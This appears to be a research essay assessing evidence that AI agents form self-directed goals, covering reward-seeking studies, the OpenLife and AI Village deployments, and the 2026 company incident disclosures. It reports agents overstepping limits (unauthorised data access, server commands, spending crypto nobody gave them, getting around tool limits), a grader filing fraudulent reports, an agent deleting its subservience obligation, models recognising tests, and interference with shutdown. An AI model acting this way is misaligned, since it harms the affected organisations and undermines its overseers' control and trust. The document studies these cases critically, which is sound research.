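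A weaker description than a long-term goal may be enough. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats motivations as a way of predicting an AI's decisions, and gives the example of a motivation to close every bracket opened in a program, which need not be part of any long-term goal. Similarly, a late version of o3 might use its beliefs about the grader whenever a task leaves something unspecified, and otherwise do as users ask.

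It is also unclear how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning of this kind, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents had failed to instil the beliefs, since they needed many attempts to get their own documents to work. The two models may also have been trained differently. For now, it is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking than that it usually does.

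### Why varied training might matter

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, considers the variety of the training as one possible pressure and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

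Suppose a model practises on 1,000 tasks of the same kind, and a particular trick, such as editing a test file, works on all of them. Training can then reinforce the trick 1,000 times. If the tasks are spread evenly over 100 kinds and the trick works on only one kind, training can reinforce it only ten times. But working out what the grader checks might still help with all 1,000 tasks.

In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed, plotted against the starting probability on log-log axes, is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold fall in that probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

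If varied training favours reward-seeking, that is a reason to link unassigned goals to broader capability in particular, because varied training is an obvious way to make a model good at many kinds of task. But following the user's instructions also works in many environments, as long as graders reward it, so variety should favour both strategies. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where graders reward something other than what users asked for. Developers could therefore make training more varied and still limit reward-seeking by finding and correcting such graders. Researchers could test both ideas by comparing models trained with equal computation on few or many kinds of task, with good or flawed graders.

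### Lessons from the search for ape language

Researchers who look for hidden goals can easily find what they expect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals people don't want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978 many researchers thought they would soon be talking to apes.

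The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped so too, but his recordings of every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of 16 signs requesting an orange. Nim could just as easily have produced it without grammar, by signing almost at random until food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the AI studies. Many rely on anecdotes, such as the well-known report that GPT-4 deceived a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the website where the model found the worker, and had used the web on the model's behalf. Many studies also lack control conditions, or have weak theories that don't specify what would count as scheming. To illustrate the weak theory, Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend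 one dessert but also given information that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two, but some studies treat the same wavering as sinister when the conflict is about shutdown. Finally, researchers too readily describe models as pretending or understanding.

The survival study is open to some of this criticism. Its controls, including the safe path, are useful, but its claim of "genuine survival instincts" goes far beyond what a handful of trials can support. The reward-seeking study avoids most of these faults. It defines reward-seeking by how the model's behaviour would change if a belief changed, runs hundreds of trials and includes comparisons that don't involve the grader.

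### Can one case be enough?

One reply is that a single case can matter even without controls. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which a model managing a share portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. That study presented the case as proof that such behaviour exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. If an agent did something disastrous once in 100,000 runs, an experiment with 300 runs would almost certainly miss it, but ten million runs would produce about 100 cases. Engineers who want to prevent the worst outcome, in the laboratory or outside it, can't wait for a precise rate.

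Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Only repeated observations would show whether the player cheats or made one mistake. Both sides have a point, because one case proves that an action is possible, and may justify blocking it, but can't prove that a goal caused it. Washoe did make two signs near a swan, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately.

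### Rival explanations and how to test them

Other studies report that models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down. Three explanations that involve no self-directed goal could account for some of that behaviour and some of the results on survival and reward.

A model may be playing a role it learned from fiction. One agent in the survival study sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack", which resembles film dialogue. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. To test this, an experimenter could keep the rules but change the story, so that energy becomes credit in an account and an agent with no credit gets no further turns. An agent that wants to keep going would have the same reason to take its neighbour's credit, but one acting out a survival drama would no longer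 have that story to follow.

Unclear instructions could also explain the refusals, since the agents facing the poison had to guess whether their user would rather have a dead agent or no treasure. To control for this, an experiment can tell some copies that the treasure matters more than the agent, and others that the agent must stay alive. If the first group always goes for the treasure and the second always refuses, the earlier refusals were probably guesses about what the user wanted. If agents in the first group still refused on a path where they could deliver the treasure, that would be much better evidence that survival competes with the task.

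A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflicting preferences in the prompt, one version of o3 reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 likewise treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' style. A reward-seeking model could therefore pass a test for reward-seeking. One control is to teach the model the preferences through documents beforehand, so that the prompt contains no obvious conflict. Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long this will work, since a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise behave.

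## Observation of long-running and deployed agents

A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Researchers therefore also watch agents that run for weeks outside tests, much as field biologists follow wild baboons. This lets them see behaviour that nobody set up, including behaviour too slow or rare to appear in an hour. But the causes are hard to identify. If a baboon troop moves to another valley, the cause could be drought, a leopard or a quarrel, and the biologist can't repeat the month with one of these removed.

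The AI Village is a public project that has kept a group of agents running since April 2025. Adam Binksmith, who works on the project, compares it in Shaastra's *how ai agents societies evolve* to "creating an ecosystem that an anthropologist can go into and study".

Agents are easier to follow than baboons if somebody keeps their logs, but outsiders often have only traces of what the agents did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. An edit history records what agents wrote but not the instructions they were following, and without those instructions nobody can tell whether a goal was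 assigned or self-directed.

### Twelve weeks in OpenLife

Szeider's agents with no task ran for only ten cycles each. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with internet access and no assigned task. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model. A timer woke each agent at intervals and added to its prompt the files it had written about who it was and how to act. The agent could then write, program, post online, or talk to people and the other agents on Discord.

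Each model call drew money from a budget, and Masumori and colleagues treated an empty budget as death. They wanted the agents to have something at stake, in line with Barandiaran and colleagues' condition that an agent's actions can fail by its own standard.

At first the timer woke the earliest agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

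### What counts as spontaneous

Masumori and colleagues sorted about 10,500 Discord messages to find out how much the agents did on their own initiative. They counted a message as a reaction if a person or another agent had written in the preceding 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. In the first weeks, nearly all the messages were reactions.

The researchers then looked at the standing prompt, which came with the software they had built on. It described the agent as a personal assistant and instructed it to stay silent when idle. It also contained the sentence "You have no independent goals", followed by a ban on self-preservation and on seeking resources or power. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" in the agents' records to "Self" and "Other".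 The number of spontaneous messages rose steeply afterwards.

The agents' change in behaviour is better evidence of how strongly a standing prompt shapes an agent's initiative than of the agents having held back goals of their own. An agent that simply follows its prompt would also keep quiet when told that it is an assistant without goals and become active when told that it is alive.

The 15-minute rule also has a weakness. Suppose an agent posts at times that have nothing to do with anyone else's messages, and the others write at random, *m* times an hour on average. The chance that nobody has written in the last quarter of an hour is

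P(counted as spontaneous) = e^(−m/4)

The rule classifies 14% of this agent's posts as spontaneous when others send eight messages an hour, and 61% when they send two, even though the agent hasn't changed. In May the number of messages fell while the spontaneous share stayed high, which a quieter channel could partly explain. A quieter channel doesn't explain the rise after the prompt changed as well, because the number of spontaneous messages went up, not only their share. However, the timer often triggered even those messages.

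### One book for five dollars

No agent earned enough to keep itself running before the starting balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. Around day 79, sami put a short book of its essays on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, a third of the daily allowance. This was the first money any of the agents had earned without being given a task.

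Masumori and colleagues blame this partly on the internet, where sign-up forms and telephone checks assume a human user. But they also conclude that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is markedly weaker at finding and solving problems that would help it persist. An agent told to build a payment page is given a goal and a way of knowing when it is done, while an agent left with a shrinking budget has to notice that money is the problem, think of something strangers might pay for, and recognise when an idea isn't working. They suggest separating goal-setting from the work, so that one layer of the system gives concrete tasks to another that is good at solving them.

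This fits METR's finding that current models do badly at work that calls for judgment. It is still an impression from running the system, because nobody told a matching group of agents to earn $15 a day. The AI Village is a rough comparison. In the summer of 2025 its staff told agents to open online shops and compete for profit, and the winner, Claude Opus 4, made $126 in about three weeks. So an older model with an explicit order earned 25 times as much as sami. But the Village's customers were often its own viewers, so some of the difference probably comes from having an audience to sell to.

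The agents also did a great deal that earned nothing. One of them, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music. This is the study's best candidate for a self-directed goal, because uro kept producing music that nobody had asked for. But each newly started copy of uro may only have been acting on files that described it as a composer. By contrast, another agent, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one.

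### Changes that nobody can separate

Masumori and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say they can't cleanly separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of the new prompt, which was one of several changes. They kept adding memory functions, sensors and tools, often because an agent had asked for them. People opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial-life project, and sometimes discussed it, so their reflections on survival may have come from reading about the project.

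A measurement of how the agents diverged has a similar problem. A program turned each text into a list of numbers that represented its content, and the researchers calculated how well the texts clustered by agent. For work the agents did without an incoming message, the clusters were barely separate in early April, most distinct in mid-May and still fairly distinct in June. In conversation, the agents stayed hard to tell apart. Differences between models can't explain the whole rise, because each agent kept the same model throughout. But the score pools all six agents, and the most informative comparison would be between the two that shared Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those two diverged as much as any other pair, their different histories would explain it.

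The researchers saw no agent try to seize resources or escape its limits. But people controlled the money and could stop any agent, so this is weak evidence about what the agents would do with more freedom.

### The AI Village

OpenLife's agents had no assigned goals, whereas the AI Village usually assigns one goal to the whole group for a week or more. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and keeps its own notes. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, covers 19 models and 16 goals from April to December of that year, such as raising money for charity and building an audience for a newsletter. Newer models generally stayed on task for longer:

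| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 regularly left the assigned goal to work on spreadsheets | GPT-5.2 had not done so |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up, and spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped | Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8 chess matches and made 8 exhibits for an online museum | Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and made 18 exhibits |

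The trend is consistent with the experiments on goal drift, but the Village has only one running copy of each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, wrote in its notes that the software was broken, and then took its next misclick as confirmation. A fresh copy might never have formed that belief. GPT-5.2 also joined late in the year, so it had only a few weeks to go wrong.

More capable agents did not always get better results either. *More capable AI, less money raised*, by AI Digest, which runs the Village, reports that when the Village repeated its charity drive in 2026, newer models raised less than the $1,984 raised the year before. AI Digest doesn't conclude that the newer models are worse at raising money, because the circumstances had also changed.

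The focus of o3 and GPT-5 on spreadsheets comes closest to a self-directed goal. Tekofsky writes that both models neglected their assigned goals for weeks at a time in favour of spreadsheets, and that such tendencies "overrode explicit instructions". According to AI Digest's timeline, whose summaries a language model wrote, o3 spent its time looking through its browser history for a spreadsheet during a week when the agents were supposed to play games.

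The work continued although nobody had asked for it. It could still be a habit, if training had rewarded orderly tables in many office tasks, or the agents may have been following old notes that listed the spreadsheet as unfinished. o3 also tended to fill gaps with invented data and later mistake it for real data, so it may have been looking for a document that never existed. The Village's staff could at least test whether old notes were the reason by starting separate groups of agents with empty memories.

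The Village has also had free weeks. In May 2025 the agents wrote a science fiction epic of 160 sentences together, and in August they began a project to collect environmental data. In October they made generative art, news digests and programs that used NASA's data, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025). The agents made these choices because the staff had told them to choose. In December AI Digest (2025) also required something "entirely new" and asked the agents to record that in their memories.

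Agents sometimes kept pursuing an assigned goal after the assignment was over. When the shop competition ended in July 2025, the staff announced a holiday, and the agents spent two days of it trying to fix their shops, though the holiday message allowed this. The shops were letting customers buy each T-shirt in only one size.

The agents usually dropped what they were doing readily when given new instructions. In Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky describes writing to ten agents that were busy with other things. All ten praised the idea and changed direction at once. The agents seem to have been about as ready to give up most of their projects.

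Running agents in the open doesn't stop them from thinking they are being tested. By late 2025, the Village's agents often assumed they were in training or under evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation" while using the real internet.

### The incidents of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published cases of agents that had taken unauthorised actions during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by the middle of the month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories and gives few details of each, partly to protect the organisations affected.

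An unauthorised action can arise in at least three ways. An agent may pursue its assigned task too far, overriding limits it knows about. It may misread what it has permission to do. Or it may act for a goal that has no source in the task, and only this would point to a self-directed goal. The published descriptions allow a provisional sorting:

| Company | What happened | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
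| OpenAI | During a research task, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission | Task pursued too far |
| OpenAI | While looking up public data, a model entered and changed an organisation's internal systems | Task pursued too far |
| OpenAI | A model completed a task by paying with cryptocurrency that nobody had given it | Misread permission |
| OpenAI | A model working as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings | Unclear |
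| OpenAI | An agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" | Unclear, possibly no source in the task |
| Anthropic | Claude reached data behind a restriction | Task pursued too far |
| Anthropic | Claude got around limits on its own web tool | Task pursued too far |
| Anthropic | Claude ran commands on a server without authorisation | Probably task pursued too far |
| Anthropic | Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Unclear, possibly misread permission |

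Of OpenAI's 19 cases, two fit the first class, one fits the second and none clearly fits the third. Two more are unclear and the other 14 remain unclassified, so the distribution across the full set could be quite different. Anthropic's rows are categories that may each contain several cases. Three of the four fit the first class at least roughly, and none clearly fits the third.

Forlini's earlier *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes the agent that removed its obligation. The removal sounds like a bid for independence, but an agent might also delete a line because the line slowed its work. Classifying the case requires knowing what the agent had been asked to do and whether it used its new freedom for anything else.

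IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send a police department a message about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched a description. If the model was asked to test web forms, it may have thought that submitting one was part of the task. The invented memory would then be filler text, like a made-up name that a tester types into a box. This is only a guess, since we don't know what the task was.

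The first two classes also overlap. The model that spent the cryptocurrency wrote that it was unsure whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". It may have honestly misjudged the rules, or wanting to finish the task may have made a bad argument look good. An experimenter could show the same wallet to two copies of the model, one that needs the money for its task and one that doesn't, and ask both whether they may use it. If only the copy that needs the money says yes, the task is affecting its judgment about permission. Anthropic seems to suspect something like this in its own models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes similar incidents from the summer to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as to security failures.

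Training may have strengthened such behaviour. In the hospital data case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues, in a passage Forlini quotes, that when graders miss cheating, they make it more likely next time. Reward-seeking could arise in the same way, but an agent that takes shortcuts because they were rewarded in the past is still working on the task it was given.

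These disclosures are unlikely to reveal harmless self-directed goals, because companies search their records for break-ins and broken rules. An agent that spent its idle time on a history of a shop's software would not appear in them. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has the same slant by design, as it collects cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of its 44 cases so far, 25 combine overstepping the task with some form of deception.

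### Limited capability and low risk

Anthropic judged that the October cases had done very little harm. It had also claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing aims that people don't want was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They did not think Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

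A model with a harmful goal but too little skill to achieve it would leave much the same mild record of incidents as a model with no such goal. If the first model became more skilled, the risk would grow even if its goals stayed the same. More serious incidents from later models would therefore not be enough to show that greater capability had produced new goals.

### Why incident counts don't give a rate

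Most of the incidents involve recent and capable models, which might suggest that capability makes agents overstep more often. But the number of incidents that become public depends on at least three things:

public incidents = uses × rate per use × share noticed and disclosed

Suppose a weaker model works on 1,000 tasks and oversteps in two, while a stronger one works on 100,000 and oversteps in ten. If every incident becomes public, the stronger model will have five times as many reported incidents, but its rate will be 0.01%, compared with 0.2% for the weaker one. Companies rarely publish how much they use each model, and they tend to give their newest models the longest tasks and the most access.

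Detection also varies. OpenAI learned of three of its June incidents only in August or September, so a count made in October will miss many recent cases. A company that starts searching its old records will also seem to have had a sudden rise in incidents.

Even when the number of uses is known, it is unclear which ones to count when calculating a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. The first covered about 141,000 records of tests in which the model might have had an internet connection, and found three cases, or one in 47,000. A later search covered about 481 million records of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added records gave the model little opportunity to gain such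 access. It is just as unclear what to count as one incident. The 17,000 posts on the German wiki make up a single episode, and so does one message to the police.

A test that gives several models the same task comes much closer to providing a rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left them connected to the real internet. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that these 17 came from nine of that model's 43 runs, or 21%. The other six models went outside the scope in only one of their 79 runs, which was a run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

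With so few runs, the true figure for Mythos 5 could be between about 11% and 35%, which is still far above the other models. The cause is harder to establish, because Mythos 5 differs from the others in training as well as capability, some of the prompts contained mistakes, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. Stokel-Walker quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks the models did what people had set them up to do: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several companies take unauthorised routes whenever these look useful. On either view, the agents were pursuing the goal of the test. A count like this also can't separate restraint from lack of skill, because a weaker model that stayed within bounds may not have got far enough to find an unauthorised route.
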